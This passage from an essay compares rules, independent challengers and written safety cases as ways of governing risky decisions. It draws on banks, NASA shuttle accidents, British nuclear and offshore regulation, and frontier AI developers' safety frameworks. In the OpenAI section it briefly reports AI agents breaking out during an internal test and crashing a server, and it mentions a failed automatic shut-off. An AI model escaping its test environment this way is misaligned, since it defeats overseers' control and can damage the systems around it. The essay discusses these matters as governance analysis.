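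That last figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model being roughly right. The comparison also favors discretion, because random selection uses no information about the plants. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. A formula that ranked plants by industry, size and past readings might have beaten both the inspectors and the random schedule, and Grove's results give some reason to think so. The experiment did show that a rule requiring equal attention to all plants can waste effort when a few cause most of the harm and officials have some idea which ones.

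### Sorting the decisions at an AI developer

Rules have the advantage when similar cases come up often and people soon learn the outcomes. Someone can then fit a formula, or notice that a limit is wrong and correct it. Rules can also work for rare events if specialists understand the physics, as they do with stacked plutonium waste. Judgment is more useful when a case has a feature the rule's author did not foresee, or when the people or systems under inspection can learn the rule and adjust to it. For example, a factory that knows its inspection date can run cleanly that day.

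By these standards, some of a frontier AI developer's decisions suit fixed rules and others need judgment. Checking that the tested model had the same tools as the product belongs on a checklist, now that the need for the check is known. Fixed rules also suit much of the monitoring of AI agents at work, which can produce thousands of alerts and leaves little time for deliberation. The automatic shut-off that failed at OpenAI was meant to be a rule of this kind. Deciding whether a new ability makes a model too dangerous to release needs judgment. The dozen launches that David Robinson worked on at OpenAI involved different models and are far too few to derive a formula from.

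It is hard to decide whether rules or judgment should govern release decisions. They are new, which is a reason to trust people's judgment, but they are also made under commercial pressure, which is Hopkins's reason not to. A company could partly address this by fixing in advance the results that block a release, and letting reviewers add reasons for delay but not waive those on the list. A rule of this kind at Texas City would have kept the trailer at least 350 feet away and still let a manager act on the technician's warning. This approach would also cause some needless delays, which a company might not tolerate for long.

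Developers could test most of this. For monitoring, a company could sort the same alerts twice, once by a fixed rule and once by human reviewers, then thoroughly investigate a random sample, including alerts dismissed both times. If the reviewers were right more often than wrong when their decisions differed from the rule's, they should keep their discretion. The company should repeat the test with staged incidents that are new to the reviewers and that the rule was not designed for, because a rule that does well on familiar cases may fail on those.

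Release decisions have too few outcomes for that, but a company could plant known flaws in test reports, such as a missing tool, and record whether the checklist or the reviewers caught them. It could also give reviewers the same evidence with different release dates. If they were more lenient when the date was closer, Hopkins would be right about that decision, and the company should set the threshold beforehand. Evaluators could check whether a model or its developers had adapted to a test by running a version that neither had seen. If the scores differed greatly, the company could not safely base the decision on the fixed test alone.

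## Whether an independent challenger changes decisions

Reviewers who are allowed to delay a release still depend on others to act on what they find. The team that owns the decision can show them too little, ask for their opinion too late, or read their objection and go ahead anyway. Banks, nuclear operators and space agencies have set up challenge functions to prevent this. Researchers have studied banks most closely, and two large studies there found conflicting results.

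### How a challenge proceeds

At the invented AI developer, a challenger who receives only the engineer's form can check little more than whether the boxes are consistent. To notice the missing tools, the challenger has to see how the engineer set up the test and what customers will get, and should ideally have a copy of the model to retest. The engineer's team should not choose what to hand over, because even an honest team will leave out whatever it has not thought of.

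If the challenger objects while the engineer is still planning the test, adding tools takes a few days. Raising the same objection just before the launch would stop the launch, so the challenger will want to be much surer first. But someone who helped plan the test will later be judging partly their own work, so the company may want a different person for the final review.

The challenger then needs to take the objection to someone who can overrule the team. If that person is the head of the product, who also sets the challenger's pay, the objection will probably go no further. The chief executive can overrule the head of the product but usually wants the release too, which is why many companies also let the challenger go to the board.

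At a minimum, a challenger can give advice. A company can also require the decision-maker to answer in writing, let the challenger delay a release until more evidence arrives, or grant the challenger a veto. A veto gives the challenger the most power, but its holder shares the blame for every decision to release or not, and colleagues will press for agreement before the formal review begins. An adviser who is overruled at least leaves a record of the disagreement.

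### What bank regulators asked for

Banks use mathematical models to make estimates, such as how much they could lose on their loans. In guidance that bankers know as SR 11-7, U.S. regulators warned that a bank can lose money by acting on a wrong model or by using a sound one for the wrong purpose. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, first issued the guidance in April 2011. The FDIC (2024), the federal insurer of bank deposits, has republished it.

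SR 11-7 made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. A reviewer who finds a flaw that the bank then ignores has not met this definition. The regulators said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have better incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from the people who built it, and when pay and company culture support criticism. A reviewer whose bonus depends on getting models into use has a reason not to look hard for flaws. Competence means enough technical skill to understand the model and find fault with it. Influence comes from formal authority, standing among colleagues and the backing of senior managers. The regulators also advised judging independence by reviewers' actions and the results,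 since a separate reporting line alone is weak evidence of it.

In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. They kept effective challenge, and now ask for challengers with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. Independence has replaced incentives in this list, but it is a narrower idea, because a reviewer can sit in a separate department and still earn a bonus that rises with the number of models approved.

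The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow its guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The agencies also withdrew an examination booklet on the subject, and they expect the new guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and many readers found it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places.

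This could reduce paper compliance, because banks have less reason to build a file on every model for the examiner. It could also weaken the challengers, who could previously warn a reluctant manager that examiners would object. The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance as too new and fast-changing, so neither effect will apply to them directly. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks should manage these systems.

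### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. NASA and its contractors formed a team to assess the damage, and the engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

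The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, none of which succeeded. The chair of the mission's management team stopped one after asking who had a "requirement" for the pictures and failing to trace the request to the engineers who wanted them. On February 1, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but possible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

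The engineers knew a good deal about the shuttle, but they had no authority to order the pictures they wanted. The investigators noted that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and they needed the pictures to do that. NASA also had safety staff whose job was to challenge the managers, but they depended on the shuttle program for money and said little.

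Lack of influence was only part of the problem. The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model built from tests on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam, and they told managers that they saw no danger to the flight. They had serious doubts about the estimate, but most of these had been lost by the time a manager summarised it for the management team. Challengers with more influence might have got the photographs, but they might also have relied on the same estimate and not insisted on them.

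The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would decide for itself what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA first gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. It later moved much of the work to the engineering directors at its research and flight centers, with separate lines of authority for safety and medical matters. Program managers still decide how to run their programs, but they need the technical authority's agreement to depart from a requirement in its field. NASA also created a formal dissent procedure that lets people take a disagreement as high as the administrator.

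In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off from part of its tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew on July 4 and returned safely.

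The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, because a shuttle could survive many launches with a dangerous flaw, as Columbia had. But Griffin, who was responsible for the decision, heard the objection before the launch in the objectors' own words and had to answer it. In 2003 the people making the decision had barely heard the doubts.

### Internal regulators at British nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, expects each operator to have its own challengers, whom the industry often calls internal regulators. They work outside the plant's management chain. They inspect work on site and arrange for independent specialists to review safety cases before the operator relies on them. ONR expects internal regulators to be able to take a concern to the board.

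Operators must also refer important safety proposals to a nuclear safety committee that includes people from outside the operation. The committee only advises, so the operator keeps the decision and the responsibility for it. However, an operator that intends to reject the committee's advice must notify ONR, the outside regulator, and give its reasons. ONR therefore learns of a serious disagreement while there is still time to step in. NASA's engineers had no comparable route for their concerns in 2003.

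This arrangement's contribution to safety is difficult to determine. Every licensed site in Britain has it, so there are no similar sites without it to compare, and serious nuclear accidents are too rare to reveal a difference. The records of rejected advice would be more informative, particularly if operators often changed their plans to avoid sending ONR a notice.

### What happened when banks appointed risk officers

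In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than seventy of the largest U.S. bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five highest-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

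Companies with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average share-price loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed 157 large U.S. banks over the same years and found a less encouraging result. After a bank appointed a chief risk officer, its holdings of new and risky derivatives rose. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, and some of the newer kinds caused heavy losses in 2008.

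Pernell and colleagues propose two reasons. Many risk officers had learned to see their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, so they recommended derivatives that looked profitable by that standard. The researchers also suspect that traders and their managers watched themselves less closely once somebody else was responsible for risk. They call this "organizational licensing", after experiments in which people who have just done something good allow themselves to behave worse.

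Both studies cover large American banks from 1995 to 2010, so country and period cannot explain the disagreement. The difference in the outcomes they measure might. A bank can buy derivatives to protect itself, so one that holds more of them may still lose less on its worst days. Pernell and colleagues chose types of derivatives that turned out to be dangerous, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

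The studies also measured different things about the risk officer. Pernell and colleagues counted appointments, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli rated banks highest when the officer had high pay and rank and the board was attentive. An officer with a title but no standing could give traders a false sense of security without restraining them. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid support this reading in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). They found that banks did better in the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

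Giving more influence to a risk officer who believed in the derivatives would not help, however, because the officer would use it to recommend more of them. The regulators' three conditions must therefore all be met at once. Raising a reviewer's rank can make things worse if the reviewer has the wrong incentives or misunderstands the risk.

All three studies are open to the objection that banks choose their own arrangements. A bank about to expand its trading may hire a risk officer because of the expansion, and a cautious bank may pay its risk officer well because it is cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli, and Pernell and colleagues, allowed for lasting differences between banks by comparing each bank with itself over time, but this does not rule out a change of strategy that led to both the appointment and the trading. The difference between a title and real standing seems to me the most likely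 explanation of the conflicting findings, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan, regardless of their own opinion of it. Charles Schwenk combined the laboratory experiments on this practice in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. People who received a plan and a devil's advocate's criticism of it generally made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation.

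Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared the devil's advocate with someone who really disagreed, in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). People produced more solutions, and better ones, with a sincere dissenter than with any of three versions of the devil's advocate, even the one in which they knew the advocate believed the assigned position. People apparently treat an objection differently when they know someone was told to make it.

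These results are compatible, because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with sincere dissent. Neither shows what happens when a company has money at stake. The participants were mostly students working on a task for an hour or so, and Nemeth and colleagues counted ideas, not changed decisions. A permanent reviewer also falls somewhere between an assigned critic and a sincere dissenter, since the job requires criticism but the reviewer may believe it. The experiments do give the hypothetical developer a reason to pick a reviewer who already doubts the test, and to let that person drop objections that turn out to be wrong, since colleagues soon learn to discount someone who objects to everything.

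### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI has published one of the fullest descriptions of a challenge function at a frontier AI developer. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, and write a report on what it can do. If the model is capable enough, they write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent that, how well those safeguards work, and what risk remains. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and may ask outside experts for an opinion. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds them inadequate, propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

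At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who is expected to rotate. They can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. OpenAI records the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, so there would be an internal record if leaders overruled the group.

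By the bank regulators' standards, the group is probably competent, but its incentives are more doubtful because the people whose decision it examines choose its members. Its influence depends on those same people. The group also relies on staff reports for its evidence, so it might not notice missing tools unless the staff had described the test fully.

A challenge function also has no effect on decisions that never reach it. In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati said chief executive Sam Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one witness's account of events before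 the 2025 framework. A company can guard against this problem by not letting the person who wants a release decide whether it needs a review.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more independence. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel that can halt releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said its concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Kolter sits only on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, while the foundation's other directors also sat on the board of the business when the company restructured in 2025.

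Kolter's testimony in the Musk case is the most direct evidence that a challenger has changed anything at an AI developer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of that restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for information or more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. The campaign points out that the public doesn't know when or why this happened. It also found no sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the U.S. government, which should at least make the committee better at judging technical evidence.

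In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, before the advisory group had any release to review. According to Not For Private Gain, staff connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the board committee about the earlier warnings. The framework requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest level of danger, but a challenge tied mostly to release comes too late for a model that can do harm during testing.

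OpenAI has been changing these arrangements. In May 2026 it published a separate document for legal purposes, which the campaign believes gives the advisory group a smaller role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the two documents as working together, with the older one still covering practices that go beyond legal requirements. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also revising the older framework.

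OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The first review comes before launch but after the isolated training and testing in which the July incident began. During that training and testing, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and does not specify who decides when the group takes part.

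OpenAI has also moved the people who did this work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputed. The article adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, which is a reason to spread the work out. Pernell and colleagues had a similar worry about banks. But if the work is spread out, specialists who report to product managers may lose the distance that made their criticism useful.

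### Anthropic and the other published frameworks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has relied more on one senior person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a Responsible Scaling Officer who, with the chief executive, approves decisions to train or release models. The officer also makes sure that the safety policy has enough resources. Before deciding, the two seek comments from inside and outside the company, and internal teams sometimes review the evidence. They then share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy.

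Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them. Someone who approves a release cannot also be its independent critic, so the independent challenge here has to come from the internal reviewers, and the policy did not make them a standing body. Anthropic also committed to a roughly annual outside review, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the officer received the reports without assessing whether the officer's conclusion was sensible.

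Stelling and colleagues, who worked with the research organization SaferAI, rated the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries. OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and the chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 50 percent, on whether they had people to challenge management. Seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on this measure. The table shows six companies' percentage scores on four ways of checking management.

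| Company | Challenge function | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Meta | 25 | 0 | 0 | 10 or less |
| Microsoft | 10 or less | 25 | 50 | 10 or less |
| Google DeepMind | 10 or less | 0 | 10 | 10 or less |
| xAI | 10 or less | 0 | 10 | 10 or less |

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may not reflect how strong their reviewers are or whether the company listens to them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Some of the scoring is also generous. NVIDIA earned its 50 percent partly for interviewing its engineers about risks, which could inform a challenge but does not make anyone responsible for raising one.

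The frameworks also change. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic released a new version of its policy that removed its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. An internal reviewer who wants to stop a release can no longer cite that commitment and needs another argument.

### What internal audit would add

An internal auditor could check whether the challengers affect decisions. Gomez and colleagues say an auditor should examine release decisions and the power to override safeguards, among other things. At OpenAI, the auditor could compare the advisory group's recommendations with what the company did, then report to the board how often leaders had overruled the group and whether their reasons were sound. The auditor wouldn't need to be better than the group at judging a model to do this.

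The auditor would need more than policies and organization charts. Gomez and colleagues list staff interviews, incident records, test results, logs and code as possible sources, and propose secure rooms to protect secrets. They also note that outside checks seldom cover developers' internal use of unreleased models, which is where the Hugging Face incident started.

The suggested audit schedules range from annual to continuous. At the cited pace of one major new model about every 110 days, a company auditing once a year would release three models between audits. More frequent audits take up the time of the safety staff the auditor is supposed to help. An auditor could instead review a sample of decisions each quarter and immediately examine any case in which leaders overruled their advisers or skipped a review.

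### Evidence that would decide the matter

Since 2015 the Federal Reserve has required the largest bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer. Researchers could compare banks that had to appoint one with banks just below the size threshold. This would largely rule out the possibility that banks appointed a risk officer because they were about to take more risk. If risk-taking rose only where the new officer had low pay and no route to the board, the explanation based on standing would be right. If it rose as much under powerful officers, companies should worry more about what their risk officers believe. Few banks are close to the threshold, so the result might be imprecise.

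An AI developer could run a better test on its smaller releases, which are more numerous. Before any challenger saw the evidence, each team would write down what it intended to release and with which safeguards. The developer would then assign releases at random to a reviewer who could only advise, a reviewer who could hold the release, or the ordinary process. Comparing the plans with the final decisions would show how much each kind of reviewer changed the plans. The developer should also count the errors in the evidence teams submit. If teams that expect a reviewer make more errors than the others, they are leaving the checking to someone else, as Pernell and colleagues think traders did.

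The largest releases are too few for an experiment, but OpenAI could already disclose what it did during the two delays its board committee requested. That would show whether the committee changed the decision, by leading the company to strengthen a safeguard or run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or only postponed the release of the same model with the same safeguards by a few weeks.

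## What safety cases have done in other industries

A decision is easier to review when the team has written down why it believes the decision is safe. Companies in several British industries must do this in a safety case. The nuclear industry adopted safety cases first, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and offshore oil, the railways and the armed forces followed, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016).

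### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a hospital has a diesel generator to keep its intensive care ward running during a power cut, and an engineer writes a safety case for it. Her top claim is that the ward will never be without electricity for more than 15 seconds. The context for that claim is the ward's current equipment and a power cut of up to 24 hours. If the ward doubled its beds, she would have to argue the case again.

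The top claim is too broad to test directly, so she divides it into three sub-claims and finds evidence for each. She also has to explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim and look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence counts | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator will start by itself | A technician has started it every month for five years | An engine that starts in a test will start in a power cut | The technician uses a button, which bypasses the automatic switch |
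| It can power the whole ward | The maker rates it at 400 kilowatts, and the ward has never used more than 250 | The engine still performs as it did when new | The engine may have lost power with age |
| The fuel will last 24 hours | The tank holds 2,000 litres, and the engine burns 70 an hour | Fuel in the tank can reach the engine | The fuel pump may run on mains electricity |

The first row has the most impressive evidence but the weakest step. The generator has passed sixty tests in a row, but none of them involved the sensor that has to detect a real power cut or the switch that has to start the engine and connect the ward.

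A checklist for the same generator might cover a test start this month, a full tank, a load below the maker's rating and an up-to-date service record. The hospital would pass all four checks. But the engineer writing the safety case has to write a sentence connecting the tests to a power cut, and may notice that it is false. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report for NASA, calls this explicit argument the method's main novelty, since standards essentially specify only the evidence. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) compares a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, where researchers explain what their results mean.

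The engineer can answer the defeater by cutting the mains supply one night with extra staff standing by. If the hospital thinks this is too dangerous, it can accept the defeater openly by recording that the ward depends on a switch nobody has tested and having a senior manager decide whether to live with that. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, argues in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) that the search for defeaters should stop only when the argument is indefeasible, which means so thorough that no new information would overturn it. Nobody can be certain of that for a hospital generator, but trying to meet the standard means looking for reasons the engineer is wrong as well as evidence that she is right.

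She could also write "monthly tests demonstrate reliable starting" and move on.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and the engineers feared that the rubber rings sealing the joints between sections of each booster would spring back too slowly in the cold to keep hot gas in. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest launch so far.

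Their evidence was incomplete. The coldest launch had produced the worst leak past a seal, but gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the recommendation on these grounds, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. The engineers repeated their objections, but a senior executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the managers then voted to approve the launch. A seal failed the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

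Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that his side had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He said this reversed the usual practice, in which the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready.

Reversing the burden of proof mattered because no shuttle had launched below 53°F, and the evidence was too weak to show whether the seals would hold in the cold. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. If the managers had instead been required to prove that the seals would hold, the same uncertainty would have kept Challenger on the ground.

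They would also have needed to look at the flights without seal damage. The teleconference concentrated on the flights with damage. The commission later included both and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. Anyone trying to show that cold launches were safe would have had to look for cold flights without seal damage, and would have found none.

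Under NASA's formal rules, anyone who wanted to launch Challenger had to show that it was safe, but during a conversation managers reversed this burden and expected engineers to show that it was unsafe. A requirement to put the argument in writing might have made this harder, because someone would have had to sign a statement explaining why the seals would hold in freezing weather. Columbia's engineers faced the same reversal 17 years later.

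### Piper Alpha and the new offshore rules

On July 6, 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The other pump failed that night, and the operators started the first one without knowing the valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people.

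The platform had a permit-to-work system, in which written permits tell each shift which equipment is out of use. A permit for the missing valve existed, but the operators who started the pump did not see it. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *INDUSTRY EMBRACES CULLEN REPORT RECOMMENDATIONS*, Trevor Evans of the Institution of Chemical Engineers concluded that companies must not treat such a system as a "charm". Lord Cullen's inquiry also found that government inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test its safety properly.

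Cullen published his report on November 12, 1990, and the government immediately accepted all 106 recommendations, according to Barrell (1992). Responsibility for offshore safety passed to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Regulations that took effect in 1993 required a safety case for each installation, and from the end of November 1995 a company could not legally operate an installation until HSE had accepted its safety case. The company had to show that it had reduced the risk of a major accident to as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

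HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that companies had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying. HSE examined 13 installations whose safety cases had enough figures to compare the risk before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19.

These were forecasts from the companies' own safety cases, and they assumed the companies would finish the work. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. HSE also warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause, because the disaster had already led companies to make improvements. When researchers asked 21 companies what had changed the way they managed safety, nine credited the regulations at least in part. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report.

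There is better evidence that the process changed equipment. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 problems that a company had to solve before they would accept its case, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. Companies' responses included installing or modifying equipment and improving fire protection on escape routes. A checklist might have led to some of the same work. Because the changes followed questions from the assessors, they are also weak evidence of what the people writing the cases would have found on their own. However, one manager told the researchers that the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles".

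Other managers complained of bureaucracy, and companies often hired contractors to calculate the risks. Offshore workers were only loosely involved. In a survey of 1,102 workers, 72 percent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident in how companies handled risk. More than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases.

### The Nimrod review

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had escaped and touched an exposed part of a very hot air duct, according to a summary of the *Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, traced the danger to design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989.

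The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team finished a safety case for the Nimrod in March 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers.

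He blamed a widespread belief among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case were supposed to find out whether the aircraft was safe, but they treated the work as documenting something they already knew. Thirty years of flying was evidence, but it could not show that fuel would never reach the duct, only that it had not yet done so with fatal results. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that earlier incidents should have served as warnings.

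The failures were often basic. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified when it handed over its work. One of these was the risk of a fire at the duct, which the ministry's project team later rated as tolerable on the basis of a flawed assessment. The design had included an independent reader from the beginning, but QinetiQ, which had that role, approved the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. None of the three organizations examined the hazard properly.

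Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, and other critics treat the Nimrod accident as evidence against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* even claims that Haddon-Cave's review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave himself thought that preparing the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and that the people responsible had wasted it.

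He therefore wanted to keep the method and change how people used it. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind their writers that the purpose was "managing risk, not assuming safety" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). He also wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and no more elaborate than the danger required, and he wanted the people who operated a system to write its case instead of buying one from a consultant. He also called for an independent military airworthiness authority, which the ministry created in 2010.

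Renaming safety cases "risk cases" would probably do little by itself, since a team that believes its aircraft is safe can write a complacent risk case. Having operators write the case should help more, because they face the hazards and may know of incidents missing from the official record. They may also be the people most used to the aircraft.

### Leveson's objection

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016; first circulated in 2011) criticises the way regulators use safety cases. Leveson's best-known objection is that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe leads to confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence of safety. She thinks safety engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

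Confirmation bias could spread to the regulator too. An assessor who reads a long, well-organised argument may adopt its author's view of the system and check each step without asking what the author left out. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, was unconvinced. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, he asked why the same bias did not affect the people who check civil aircraft without safety cases. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, added that companies sometimes present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors seemed to approach them the same way. These are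 one community's impressions, but the question is fair. An engineer filling in a checklist also wants the product to pass, so Leveson's objection counts against safety cases in particular only if arguing for a conclusion makes the bias worse.

Defenders of safety cases often accept the danger and propose that a reviewer argue the opposite. For the hospital generator, the reviewer would look for evidence that the ward will lose power. She would soon ask what has to happen between the power cut and the engine starting. She should probably list the hazards herself before reading the engineer's case. Otherwise she will tend to criticise the steps in it and overlook any that are missing.

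This remedy makes a safety case depend on the quality of its critic, which was the weakness in the Nimrod safety case. It also costs more, and the experiments on devil's advocates suggest that colleagues will take a reviewer less seriously if they know she was told to argue the opposite case. But the remedy gives her something definite to attack, and it answers much of Leveson's objection while keeping the written argument.

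A fairly inexpensive experiment could test Leveson's objection. Researchers could give teams of engineers the same design with several hidden flaws, ask some teams to argue that it is safe and others to find out how it could fail, and count the flaws each group discovers. If the teams arguing for safety found about as many flaws as the others, the objection would matter much less.

### Two arguments that share an assumption

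Safety cases often support an important claim with two arguments, so that the claim still has support if one fails. The hospital engineer might argue that the generator will start because it has passed its monthly tests, and also because the maker's records show that the same model starts reliably at other hospitals. Suppose each argument has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent.

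The two arguments may not be independent. The maker's records might also come from tests with a start button, in which case both arguments assume that an engine that starts at the press of a button will start in a power cut. If this assumption were false, both arguments would be wrong. A 5 percent chance of that would account for about half the doubt about each argument.

If the assumption is true, which has a 95 percent chance, each argument can still be wrong for reasons of its own. That chance has to be about 5.3 percent to bring the total for each argument to 10 percent, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is roughly 0.10. The chance that both are wrong is then

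0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3 percent. The second argument has roughly halved the original doubt, whereas an independent one would have cut it to a tenth.

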